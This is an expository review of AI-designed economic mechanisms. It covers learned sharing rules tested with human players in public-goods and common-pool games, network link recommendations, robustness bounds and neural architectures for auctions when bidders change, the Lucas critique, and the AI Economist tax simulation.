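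*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of research by the same group, reports that the Good Shepherd, a planner trained on simulated players that learn, also encouraged contributions from real people in this game. The review also describes HCMD-zero, a method that relies entirely on human data. It starts with a random sharing rule, records how people play and vote under it, trains virtual players on the results, uses them to find a more popular rule, and then repeats these steps with new people. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The method addresses a circular problem described in the review, in which a designer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but can't learn how people behave under a good rule until she has one.

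In a last experiment, Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with 61 former players they had trained as referees, who divided the fund by hand and earned £2 for every vote they won. In groups where tail players had 4 coins, 62.4% of the new players preferred the learned rule. The referees responded less to contributions than the rule did. They were reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave too little to tail players who had contributed generously. However, they had practiced on only three full games and a short refresher, while the network had trained on about five million games of its own.

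### Managing a common pool

In Democratic AI, each round starts over with the same coins for everyone. The common-pool game adds a resource that the group can use up. The pool begins with 200 units, which players see as flowers in a field, and whatever they return to it grows by 40%. The pool holds at most 200 units, and if it reaches zero, it stays there. If the planner hands out everything, the pool stays level only when players return about 71% ($1/1.4$) of what they get.

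Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, compared their learned planner with a family of simple rules. When the pool holds $R$ and player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the previous round, a simple rule offers him

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

With $w = 1$, everyone gets an equal offer, so a player can return nothing and still benefit from what the others return. With $w = 0$, offers are proportional to past returns, so a player who returns nothing once will never receive anything again. A mixed rule sets $w = 0.5$.

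In the first experiment, 160 new groups played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule. Only 5% of games survived to the end under equal offers, compared with 30% under the mixed rule. Under the proportional rule 60% survived, but never with all four players still receiving flowers, and in some games only one player was left. Under the learned planner 65% survived, and all four players were still active in just over half of these. The researchers reported that the players' total surplus, meaning everything they kept, was about 150% higher under the planner than under the proportional rule.

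The learned planner also produced less inequality than the proportional rule. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the learned planner and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. It was about 0.1 under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because the pool tended to collapse and nobody got much. The planner's training rewarded only total surplus, so the greater equality was a by-product of keeping more people in the game.

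The planner achieved this by being strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. When players returned too little, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a fairly large offer to bring them back. The researchers tested the pool's role in simulation by giving the planner false readings of the pool's size. When the reading was 90% too low, the planner's offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. When the reading was too high, the offers became more equal.

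From this the researchers built a simple rule of their own. It uses the same formula as above, but lets $w$ depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

With 200 flowers in the pool, everyone gets an equal offer. With 190, $w$ is about 0.32, and with 180 it is about 0.10. When the pool is half full, offers are almost proportional to what players last returned. The researchers chose the exponent of 22 because it produced the highest surplus among virtual players. Smaller exponents let players back in while the pool was still low, when their offers were too small for them to participate meaningfully again.

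In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, players earned more under the simple rule and the learned planner than under the proportional rule, with no reliable difference in surplus between the first two. The simple rule produced less inequality than the other two. The researchers then trained a new planner on virtual players that had learned from more recordings, including games under the first planner and the simple rule. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, players earned slightly more under this second planner than under the simple rule, but inequality was again higher.

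Players nevertheless rated the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Each player rated only the rule they had played under, so nobody compared the two directly. The instructions also differed. Players under the simple rule read how it would respond to a full or an empty field, while players under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from the instructions. Still, the simple rule can be explained in two sentences, which is a real advantage over a neural network.

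### Playing the same game three times

A rule can succeed at first because people haven't yet worked out how to take advantage of it. Koster and colleagues therefore ran a fourth experiment in which 80 groups of four played three games in a row without changing members. Half the groups played under the second learned planner and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan for a known last round.

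Groups under the learned planner earned more in all three games. The difference was modest in the first game ($p = 0.026$) and much clearer in the second and third (both $p < 0.001$). As players got better at the game with experience, surplus grew from the first game to the third under the learned planner ($p = 0.005$) but fell under the proportional rule ($p = 0.016$).

The comparison with the proportional rule is imperfect because players under that rule had received extra instructions. These explained that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but also that a single player could earn more by keeping a larger share, which may have taught some players to free ride. The growth under the learned planner is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on that comparison. The researchers did not run the simple rule in successive games, so it is unknown whether its surplus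 would have grown too.

### How well virtual players predicted real ones

The common-pool study offers the best evidence so far that virtual players trained to imitate people can stand in for them. Koster and colleagues compared simulated games with those of the new participants on total surplus, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. The results overlapped closely under every rule, though the comparison relies largely on overlaid plots. The simple rule provided a stricter test because the virtual players had learned from 537 recorded games, none of them under that rule. The simulations still predicted that it would do about as well as the learned planner, with less inequality.

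This is better than the virtual players in Democratic AI did with votes. One reason may be that the virtual players in the common-pool study only had to play, because the planner's goal was the amount of money that players kept, while those in Democratic AI also had to vote. In the supplement to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, simulated contributions closely resemble human ones, so the weaker part was probably the model of how people judge a rule.

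The recordings for the common-pool study included 234 games played under an early prototype of the planner, so the virtual players did not have to extrapolate from simple rules alone to an entirely unfamiliar rule. A designer without such a prototype would probably get a less accurate simulation, at least in the first cycle.

The researchers also used their virtual players to simulate conditions they had not tested on people. The preprint by Koster and colleagues reports simulated games of up to 1,000 rounds, in which the pool lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under equal offers. In other simulations, surplus under the learned planner rose when the pool was larger or grew faster, although the planner had trained on only one pool size and one growth rate. When the pool was smaller or grew more slowly, results worsened about equally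 under all the rules. But the virtual players had also trained on only one pool size and growth rate, in games of 40 rounds. Both the rule and the model of people are therefore extrapolating, and these simulations would not reveal an error in the model.

### Recommending who plays with whom

A planner can also change a group's behavior without moving any money. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed 16 people in a network and had them play 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates, paying 0.05 per neighbor to give each neighbor 0.10, or defects, paying nothing. A planner then recommends links to make or break, and the players decide whether to accept.

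The researchers trained the planner on simulated players. A simple formula set each player's chance of cooperating, based on the player's own disposition, the number of neighbors the player had and how many of them cooperated. The researchers fitted this formula to data from people who had played in networks without a learned planner, then tested one trained planner on 208 new participants in 13 groups.

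Cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across all conditions. By the last round, it had fallen to 42.8% in networks that never changed. It ended at 57.0% with random recommendations and 61.2% with a rule that linked cooperators to one another and separated them from defectors. It rose to 77.7% under the learned planner.

That clustering rule followed *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which hand-programmed bots were placed among human players and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee and colleagues tested a version that used a central planner instead of bots within the network, and it did much worse. A success rate from one set of groups may therefore not carry over to another, even when the idea behind the rule stays the same.

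The learned planner treated defectors more gently than the clustering rule did. Early in the game it often recommended linking them to cooperators, and later it became more protective of cooperators. Defectors ended up with few neighbors, nearly all of whom cooperated. McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that followed the same pattern. When a cooperator was linked to a defector, the rule recommended breaking the link 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, this rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had. The planner's networks were also unusually dense, but further tests showed that density alone could not explain the result. Cooperation fell in groups whose planner added similar numbers of links without regard to how people had played, and it fell steeply in groups whose planner added as many links as possible.

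The learned planner's success might not last, because defectors under it never earned less on average than cooperators. A participant who noticed this and cared only about money would have had a reason to defect. The simulated players could not have revealed this problem, because the formula for their behavior has no term for earnings. Real participants still kept cooperating for 15 rounds, and McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform played a part. The planner's success may depend on participants who have such motives or who don't compare their earnings closely.

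### The limits of the new groups

All of these studies recruited people online. The common-pool participants, like those in Democratic AI, came only from the UK and the US. Koster and colleagues collected no demographic data, so they can't tell whether the planner works better for some ages or genders than for others. The planner's success with new participants shows that it did not depend on the particular individuals in the recordings, but it is little evidence of how the planner would do in a fishing village or a company.

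The procedures narrowed the samples further. The common-pool study discarded the roughly 10% of games in which someone dropped out. This is reasonable for a clean comparison, but people who leave are often the ones a rule serves badly. McKee and colleagues admitted only participants who correctly answered all three questions about the rules, which excluded about a quarter. Those who played therefore understood the game better than an ordinary group would.

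The groups had four members, except for McKee and colleagues' networks of 16. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (2024) cites recent studies in which larger groups cooperated more, even though each member has less incentive to contribute. Under equal sharing with a growth factor of 1.6, a coin in the investment fund returns 0.4 to its owner in a group of four and 0.1 in a group of 16. In theory, a rational player contributes nothing in a group of any size. Results from groups of four are therefore a poor guide even to whether larger groups would cooperate more or less.

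The games were also short. A session of Democratic AI took 20 to 30 minutes, with ten rounds under each rule before the vote. Effects on behavior can fade over longer play. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave players of another common-pool game a default amount to take. People took more with a high default and less with a low one, but both effects wore off, and the benefit of the low default disappeared sooner. That experiment didn't involve a learned rule, but it shows that a test that stopped early could have recorded a benefit that was about to disappear. The best evidence against such fading for a learned rule comes from the three successive common-pool games, which covered about 80 rounds.

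Finally, the players could not talk to each other. The common-pool researchers ruled out communication to find out what a planner could achieve without it. Earlier experiments had found that even non-binding talk helps groups cooperate, so a planner might add less in a group that can organize itself. Talk would also let players agree on a joint response to the rule, and the whole group could then change its behavior quickly. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that players trained by imitation will miss such sudden changes, which they compare to the spread of the telephone, which people adopted much faster once enough others had one.

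## When the mix or the number of participants changes

Koster and colleagues tested their sharing rules on groups of four, the size they had used in training, and on people much like those in their recordings. Auctions allow harder tests because economists can prove how much revenue an auction can lose from a given change in bidders' values, and computer scientists can add as many simulated bidders as they want.

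### How a frozen price loses revenue

Return to the woman selling a bicycle to a single neighbor. Her price of $100 is the best one when his value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. Suppose the top of that range moves to $a$ dollars, where $a$ is at least 100. Her frozen price now earns $100(1 - 100/a)$ on average. The best price is $a/2$, which earns $a/4$, so she loses

$$\frac{a}{4} - 100\Big(1 - \frac{100}{a}\Big) = \frac{(a-200)^2}{4a}.$$

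If the top value falls by a tenth, to $180, she earns $44.44 when she could earn $45. At $150 she loses about $4, and at $100 she loses $25. The loss is tiny at first because revenue changes little near the best price, but it grows with the square of the change. She also loses if the neighbor becomes richer. With values up to $400, her frozen price earns $75, more than before, but a price of $200 would earn $100.

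The slow start depends on values being spread out. *The Root of Revenue Continuity* (Hart and Nisan, 2025) gives an example in which they are not. A seller charges $1 to a buyer who values the item at $1.01. If his value drops to $0.99, her revenue drops from $1 to nothing, though a new price of $0.98 would recover almost all of it. Learned prices are prone to this problem. The price that earns the most on a finite sample of buyers always equals one sampled buyer's value, because the seller could raise any price between two values without losing a sale. If that buyer's value then drops at all, the seller loses the sale.

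*Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis, 2019) uses an earlier proof that an optimal auction for one item can be chosen so that it earns at least as much if the distribution of every bidder's values shifts upward. With several items this can fail, and even the best possible revenue can drop when bidders value the items more.

### How much a change in values can cost

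A general bound on the loss needs a measure of how far apart two populations are, such as the *Kolmogorov distance*. This is the largest difference, across all amounts of money, between the two populations' shares of values at or below the same amount. When the neighbor's top value falls from $200 to $180, the share of values at or below $180 rises from 90% to 100%, so the distance is 0.1.

Suppose $n$ bidders compete for one item, their values are independent and never exceed $H$, and each bidder's distribution moves by a Kolmogorov distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Brustle and colleagues proved that

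$$\text{OPT}(\widehat{\mathcal{D}}) \;\ge\; \text{OPT}(\mathcal{D}) - 3nH\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the old population, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the new one and OPT is the highest expected revenue that any auction can achieve. The possible loss grows in proportion to the distance, so half the shift means half the risk. The constant is large, however. Two bidders with values spread evenly between $0 and $200 bring in about $83 under the best auction. A shift of 0.01 can lower that by at most $12, but for a shift of 0.05 the bound allows a fall of $60. With the single neighbor and a shift of 0.1, it also allows $60, which is more than the $50 the seller earned to begin with. The true fall in the best revenue is $5.

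This inequality compares the best auction before the change with the best one after it. Brustle and colleagues also show that Myerson's auction for the old population, if left unchanged, falls short of the new optimum by at most an amount proportional to $nH\varepsilon$. The reason is easiest to see with a single price $p$, where the item sells whenever the buyer's value is at least $p$. The probability of a sale changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so revenue changes by at most $p\varepsilon$. When the share of people who valued the online course at 10 dollars fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the distance was 0.3, and revenue at a price of 10 fell by exactly $10 \times 0.3 = 3$.

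Bounds for several items weaken quickly. *Computing Simple Mechanisms* (2021) restates a 2017 result by Cai and Daskalakis about a frozen rule under which bidders come one at a time, pay an entry fee and buy at posted prices. If all values are independent and no item is worth more than 1 to anyone, a shift of size $\varepsilon$ changes the rule's revenue by at most $4nm^2\varepsilon$ for $n$ bidders and $m$ items. With two bidders and three items, that is $72\varepsilon$. Revenue from three items cannot exceed 3, so the bound is informative only for shifts smaller than about 0.04.

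RegretNet and its successors don't use posted prices, so a guarantee for them requires an argument that works for any auction. The argument uses *total variation distance*, the smallest share of a population whose values would have to change to turn it into another population. At a distance of 0.01, one can pair old bidders with new ones so that 99 pairs in 100 have identical values. If bidders still report truthfully, matched bidders submit identical bids, which a frozen auction treats identically, so its revenue can differ only in the rare cases where some pair doesn't match. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) extends such guarantees to values that are correlated across bidders and to any bounded goal, such as welfare.

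Whether people report truthfully can depend on the population. In many auctions for several items, honesty is a bidder's best strategy only on average over the values the rivals are likely to have, and that average changes when the rivals do. Brustle and colleagues show how to adjust such an auction without knowing the new population. If a bundle is worth the sum of its parts and $\rho$ is the sum of all bidders' total variation distances, the adjusted auction loses at most $nmH\rho$ in revenue, but the most a bidder can expect to gain by lying may rise by $2mH\rho$. A change in the mix of bidders can therefore give people a reason to lie. A strategyproof auction avoids this, but a learned auction with low regret may not, because its training kept regret low only for bidders drawn from the training population. An and Du warn that such auctions can stop being truthful when the distribution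 shifts.

Kolmogorov and total variation distance share a weakness, which is that they can treat a value that moves by two cents as completely changed. For the buyer who goes from $1.01 to $0.99, both distances equal 1, their maximum, and the bounds are worthless. Hart and Nisan use the *Wasserstein distance* instead, which is the average amount by which values have to move to turn one population into the other. Here it is only $0.02. For a single buyer and any number of goods, they proved that

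$$\Big|\sqrt{\text{Rev}(X)} - \sqrt{\text{Rev}(Y)}\Big| \le \sqrt{W(X,Y)},$$

where Rev is the best possible revenue from each population and $W$ is the distance between them. If the best revenue is $100 and values move by $1 on average, the new best revenue is at least $(10-1)^2 = 81$ dollars. A shift of $1 can cost much more than $1 because a seller's income may come from a few rich buyers. Suppose one buyer in a thousand values a good at $1,000 and the others value it at nothing. The seller earns $1 per buyer. If the rich buyers disappear, the average value falls by only $1, but she has lost everything.

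This theorem also concerns the best rule for each population, and the $1 price example shows that a rule that stays fixed can do far worse. Hart and Nisan proved that a seller can limit the loss from small changes in values by cutting all her prices by the same small percentage. With revenue of $100, a 5% discount guarantees at least $90 from any population within a Wasserstein distance of $0.25. The discount costs her little, but the guarantee covers only small shifts and a single buyer.

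These proofs all concern bids in auctions. They don't carry over to sharing rules such as Democratic AI's, whose popularity varied with starting wealth for reasons that involve how people react. They also help little when a bidder is added. One could treat the new bidder as someone whose value for the item has risen from zero, but if that bidder always wants the item, the Kolmogorov distance is 1 and the bound is again useless.

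### How a network can accept another bidder

RegretNet can't run when the number of bidders changes. With three bidders and ten items, it receives 30 bids, and its first layer has a separate set of weights for each of the 30 positions. A fourth bidder would add ten bids that the network has no weights for.

The separate weights also make the auction's outcome depend on the order in which bidders are listed. In *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2021) trained RegretNet with four bidders and five items, then fed it the same bids in different orders. The revenue gap between the best and worst order was mostly 3.8% to 15% of the estimated optimal revenue. Two people who made the same bids could be treated differently because one came first in the list. With six bidders and ten items, bidders who coordinated on the worst order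 for the seller could reduce her revenue by over 8%.

Their own design, EquivariantNet, solves both problems. A network is *permutation-equivariant* if reordering the bidders only reorders the results, so that each bidder still gets the same items at the same price. EquivariantNet achieves this by applying the same few weights to every bid. For each bid, a layer combines the bid itself, the average of that bidder's bids, the average bid for that item and the average of all bids. Averages can be taken over any number of bids, so the network can process a table of bids of any size. If the bidders come from the same population and the items are interchangeable, at least one optimal auction is permutation-equivariant, so the restriction doesn't rule out an optimal result.

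Transformers achieve the same flexibility with a weighted average. *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents CITransNet, a network that processes each bid together with the same bidder's other bids and the rival bids for the same item. It uses the bids themselves to calculate how much weight each one gets. A plain average dilutes the strongest rival's bid as more bidders join, but a transformer can keep giving that bid a large weight. CITransNet also receives public information about each bidder and item, so it can treat different kinds of bidders differently without depending on the order in which they are listed.

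### Three bidders in training, seven in the test

Rahme and colleagues trained EquivariantNet with one bidder and five items and ran it with two to ten items, then trained it with two bidders and three items and ran it with two to six items. In both tests, revenue stayed close to that of a RegretNet trained from scratch at each size, which serves as the re-optimized rule to compare with the frozen one. The comparisons report revenue but not regret, so they don't show whether bidders at the new sizes would still have had reason to tell the truth. EquivariantNet did not carry over well when the number of bidders changed, which Rahme and colleagues attribute to the complex interactions between bidders. Unlike an additional item, an additional bidder increases competition for the existing items.

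CITransNet did better when the number of bidders changed. Duan and colleagues trained it with three bidders and ten items, then tested it without retraining on three to seven bidders. Each bidder and each item had a public label from 1 to 10, and together the two labels roughly determined the item's value to the bidder, up to a maximum of 1. They compared CITransNet with the simple alternative of selling each item separately in Myerson's optimal auction. They measured revenue and regret, and ran the same test on a version of the network with EquivariantNet's layers in place of the transformer.

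| Bidders | Revenue, separate Myerson auctions | Revenue, frozen CITransNet | Regret, CITransNet | Regret, equivariant version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (as in training) | 6.509 | 6.872 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 7.028 | above 7.028 | below 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 7.376 | 7.395 | below 0.001 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 7.629 | 7.496 | below 0.001 | 0.079 |
| 7 | 7.837 | 7.598 | below 0.001 | 0.1 |

With three bidders, CITransNet's learned auction earned 5.6% more revenue than separate Myerson auctions, but with seven it earned 3% less. Its revenue rose by about 11% over that range, while the Myerson auctions' revenue rose by 20%. More competition raises revenue under almost any sensible auction, so a seller who watched only her income would not notice that the learned auction had fallen behind.

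Duan and colleagues also trained CITransNet from scratch with five bidders in the same setting, and it earned 7.778. The frozen version earned 7.395, about 5% less. The retrained network earned 0.402 more than the separate auctions, but the frozen one earned only 0.019 more, so adding two bidders removed nearly all of the benefit of learning. The true gap between the two networks may be slightly smaller, because the retrained network only had to keep regret below 0.003 and may have earned a little extra from that slack.

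The Myerson auctions, which economists derived by proof, work without changes for any number of bidders, whereas the network was trained only with three. These auctions turn each bid into a score, and the highest score wins if it is above zero. The scoring formula depends only on that bidder's own distribution of values, so it stays the same whether there are three bidders or seven. Likewise, in the bicycle auction, a reserve price of $100 is optimal for any number of neighbors with values spread evenly between $0 and $200.

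The regret figures matter as much as the revenue. With seven bidders, the equivariant version collected about 1.07 from each bidder on average, and a bidder could gain about 0.1 by lying. Its revenue figures assume truthful bids, so they would be unreliable once bidders noticed that lying was profitable. CITransNet's regret stayed below 0.001 at every size. To measure it, Duan and colleagues started from 100 different false bids for each bidder, improved each one in 200 small steps and kept the most profitable. Even a search this thorough can miss a better lie, and An and Du cite 2026 work that found such searches can underestimate regret.

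As with EquivariantNet, changing the number of items was easier. A CITransNet trained with two bidders and five items earned more than the separate auctions at every size from three to seven items, with regret still below 0.001. With seven items it earned 4.141 against 3.954, a lead of 4.7%, compared with 3.4% at its training size.

Researchers have since applied transformers to more complicated auctions. An and Du describe JTransNet, a 2025 design for auctions that sell several related advertising opportunities together, and report that networks of this type scale better to varying numbers of bidders and items. This means that a designer can use the same architecture for a small market and a large one, perhaps after training it on each. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues ran their tax simulation with four agents and with ten to test whether the AI Economist works at both sizes. A designer who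 wants to leave a rule in place while the market grows needs a different test, in which the rule trained at one size runs unchanged at another. CITransNet passed the first kind of test with five bidders but nearly failed the second.

### Why a larger group has different incentives

Adding a member to a group that shares a common fund changes what everyone else should do, whereas a new rival in a strategyproof auction changes what a bidder wins and pays but not how he should bid. With the investment game's growth factor of 1.6 and equal shares, a member of a group of $n$ gets back $1.6/n$ of each coin he contributes. That is 0.40 in a group of four but only 0.16 in a group of ten, although the group still gains 0.60 from the coin. Multiplying everyone's coins by ten would change none of these fractions, so the problem comes from weaker incentives to contribute rather than from larger sums.

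Cooperation also becomes harder to organize as the group grows. If $k$ of the $n$ members contribute one coin each, each contributor gets back $1.6k/n$ coins. Contributors come out ahead only if there are at least three of them in a group of four, or at least seven in a group of ten.

Now suppose a designer wants to share as equally as she can without making contributions costly. She divides a fraction $w$ of the fund equally and returns the rest to members in proportion to what they put in. A contributed coin then brings its giver

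$$1.6\,\Big(\frac{w}{n} + 1 - w\Big).$$

In a group of four, each contributed coin returns 1 to its contributor when $w = 0.5$, so half the fund can go to equal shares without contributors losing money. If the group grows to ten under the same rule, each coin returns only 0.88, and a selfish member will stop contributing. Re-optimizing the rule would lower $w$ to about 0.42. Real people often contribute at a loss, so they might not follow this arithmetic. But if a learned rule works by balancing equality against reward, that balance is tuned to one group size.

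### A frozen planner on new networks

A social network contains groups of many sizes. In the June 2026 study *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, each of 50 simulated players has a pool that they share with their direct neighbors. A player who cooperates pays into their own pool and each neighbor's pool, the pools grow by half, and a planner divides each one among its members. If a pool is shared equally and is below its maximum size, each unit paid in returns 0.50 to the giver when the pool's owner has two neighbors, but only 0.075 when the owner has 19. Players compare their earnings with a random neighbor's and tend to copy that neighbor's choice if it paid better. Players whose resources fall too low can no longer cooperate.

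Equal sharing reduced cooperation to nearly 0. Proportional sharing kept it at about 0.5 but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because defectors received nothing and became too poor to cooperate again. The learned planner is a graph neural network, which applies the same weights to every pool regardless of size. Over 200 steps on networks with a few highly connected players, it raised cooperation to nearly 1, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

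The researchers trained this planner on a fixed collection of four types of networks: those with highly connected players, regular networks (everyone has the same number of neighbors), random networks, and small-world networks (most links are local and a few are long). They then applied the planner, without further training, to newly generated networks of the same four types. On the random and small-world networks, it raised cooperation and resources at first, but both later declined and inequality rose sharply.

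Some or all of the trouble may come from the length of the runs rather than the new networks. The researchers also lengthened the runs from 200 steps in each training episode to 20,000. Even among the training networks, a few runs on random and small-world ones went badly in the second half of the 200 steps. Testing the planner on new networks for 200 steps and on the old ones for 20,000 would have separated the two explanations.

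A simpler rule fared better, maintaining high cooperation on all four types of new networks for the full 20,000 steps. The researchers approximated the planner's decisions as a mixture of equal sharing, proportional sharing and leaving resources with the pool's owner, with weights that depend on how rich the pool's members are and how many neighbors the owner has. The rule sometimes lets poorly connected owners keep more of their own pool, and it divides pools around highly connected players more equally when the members are rich. The researchers fitted the weights to the planner's behavior on a network with a few highly connected players. One likely reason the rule still worked on other networks is that it sorts owners into quarters by how their number of neighbors compares with others' in the same network, not by fixed cutoffs, so the categories still apply when the network's structure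 changes. The rule also averages over many of the planner's decisions, which may have removed reactions that suited only the training networks.

In further tests, the researchers changed the number of players, the growth rate and the maximum size of the pools. The simple rule's results were again stable, while the planner's fluctuated more. The comparison somewhat favors the simple rule, because the researchers rescaled its measure of wealth to the resource level that theory predicts for each new setting. A designer could do the same only if she knew how the new setting differed from the old one.

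The study also reuses the simple rule from Koster and colleagues' common-pool experiments. The rule shares more equally when the pool is fuller, and Koster and colleagues had optimized its exponent at 22 for groups of four. To adapt the rule to a network of 50, the researchers kept the formula but changed the exponent to 13. The simulated players copy their neighbors by a fixed formula in every test, so the study tests the rules on new networks and new group sizes, but not on people who behave differently.

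## When people change their behavior because of the rule

Unlike the simulated players in the network study, real people might stop copying their neighbors if a new rule meant that copying put them at a disadvantage. They would still be the same population by the definition used here. But a designer who has records of their behavior only under old rules needs to know what they will do under a rule they have never faced.

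### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they began to try out government policies on statistical models of the economy. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976, described such models with the equation

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ is policy and $e_t$ stands for random shocks. The numbers in $\theta$ describe behavior, such as the share of extra income that people spend. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, inserted a new policy and computed the outcome. Lucas objected that people decide what to spend and invest based partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy rule therefore changes $\theta$, and a forecast that uses the old values is wrong.

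One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. With his figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for wear, a $100 machine costs a firm $29 a year to use. A permanent 10% credit makes machines cheaper now and later, so the yearly cost falls by a tenth, to $26.10.

Now suppose the government offers the credit for only one year at a time, and after each year without it there is a one-in-five chance that it will return. In a credit year, the firm pays $90 for a machine. A year later, the remaining 85% of the machine is worth $85 because the full price is back. That year costs the firm $17.60. A year without the credit costs $30.70, since a machine bought at full price loses value if the credit returns. The credit therefore saves the firm $13.10, instead of the $2.90 it would save if the credit were permanent. Lucas concluded that the effect on investment would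 be about 4.5 times what economists would predict if they treated the credit as permanent, though he expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms adjusted slowly.

People's recorded behavior depends on the rules in force at the time, and a new rule changes how they behave. A rule that an algorithm has optimized on old records may therefore fail once people live under it.

Some records depend on the old rules more than others, depending on what they contain. A log of sales at a single price doesn't show who would have bought at half that price. Records from several rules give some evidence of how people respond when a rule changes, and Lucas thought economists had some hope of estimating that response if the changes were public and well understood. Virtual players benefit from this evidence because they learned from games played under several rules and respond to their payoffs under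 each rule.

Economists disagree about how much behavior changes in practice. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined why statistical tests often found no break in the relationships between economic variables, even though US monetary policy seemed to have changed over the previous decades. He showed that this was consistent with the Lucas critique, because the policy shifts had been limited in size and the relationships were not very sensitive to them, even in plausible models where people look ahead. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on a similar argument by Leeper and Zha (2003), who suggested that people may take a long time to notice a small enough policy change. The old estimates remain usable until people notice.

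In *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009), researchers simulated an economy in which the central bank's rule shifted by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had. The shift changed both the relationships between variables and the size of the random errors around them. Once the researchers accounted for the changing errors, they found that the critique did matter.

The argument about small changes probably applies when a seller's software moves a reserve price by a few cents, but it doesn't apply when an algorithm may choose any tax schedule. The algorithm picks the schedule that its model predicts will score highest, which may be very different from any rule in the records.

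Even so, the conclusion is only that such a rule *may* fail. Lucas went further, arguing that simulations with the models of his day could not, even in principle, give useful information about the effects of alternative policies. The common-pool experiments are evidence against such a strong claim for learned rules, since virtual players correctly predicted how people would do under a simple rule that appeared in none of their recordings. But those people could respond only by returning more or fewer flowers, whereas a taxpayer can respond in many more ways.

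### Letting simulated people relearn

The main reply to Lucas is to compute behavior instead of copying it from records. In *two-level learning*, the designer specifies what participants want and what they can do, and a learning algorithm works out how they would behave under each candidate rule. For a tax schedule $\tau$, the planner looks for

$$\max_{\tau}\; W\big(\tau, \pi^*(\tau)\big),$$

where $W$ is social welfare and $\pi^*(\tau)$ is the behavior that results when every agent maximizes its own utility under $\tau$, given what the others do. If the planner raises a tax rate, the agents' behavior changes too, and the planner judges the rate by the result.

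The best-known example is the AI Economist, which simulates an economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses. In the version published in 2022, Zheng and colleagues placed four agents on a 25-by-25 grid, or ten agents on a larger one. An agent uses one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, and earns 10 to 30 coins for it, depending on skill. Each simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner taxes income in seven brackets and divides the revenue equally among the agents at the end of each year.

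An agent with $C$ coins that has done an amount of labor $L$ has the utility

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L,$$

where a larger $\eta$ means that extra coins matter less to an agent that already has many. The planner has one of two goals. The first is an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. The other is equality times productivity, where productivity is the sum of all incomes and equality is

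$$1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}$$

for $N$ agents. If one agent has 400 coins and three have 100 each, productivity is 700, equality is about 0.57 and the product is 400. Suppose a tax leaves the rich agent with 240 coins and the others with 120 each. Total output has fallen by 14%, but equality has risen to 0.8, so the score rises to 480.

Zheng and colleagues used one neural network for all agents and all tax schedules. The network observes the current tax rates, so it can learn a different response to each schedule. Labor reduced the agents' utility only slightly at first. The researchers gradually increased this penalty, then phased in taxes the same way, because agents that faced both in full while still unskilled could end up with negative utility whatever they did and might learn not to work at all. After an early phase of random tax rates, the planner began optimizing them about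 30 million steps into a training run that used a billion samples. When it started too early, it failed to improve, partly because the agents' mistakes gave it misleading evidence about the effects of each tax.

### What the learned taxes achieved

The researchers compared the learned taxes with no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal tax schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their *elasticity*, which is how strongly incomes react to tax rates. The formula is optimal in theory in a simple economy where each agent makes a single decision about how much to work. In that economy, the learned taxes were almost the same as the formula's, which showed that the method can find a known answer.

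In the economy with houses and trade, the learned taxes did better than the formula. In a world with four connected regions and four agents, they raised weighted utility by 8% and equality times productivity by 12%. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

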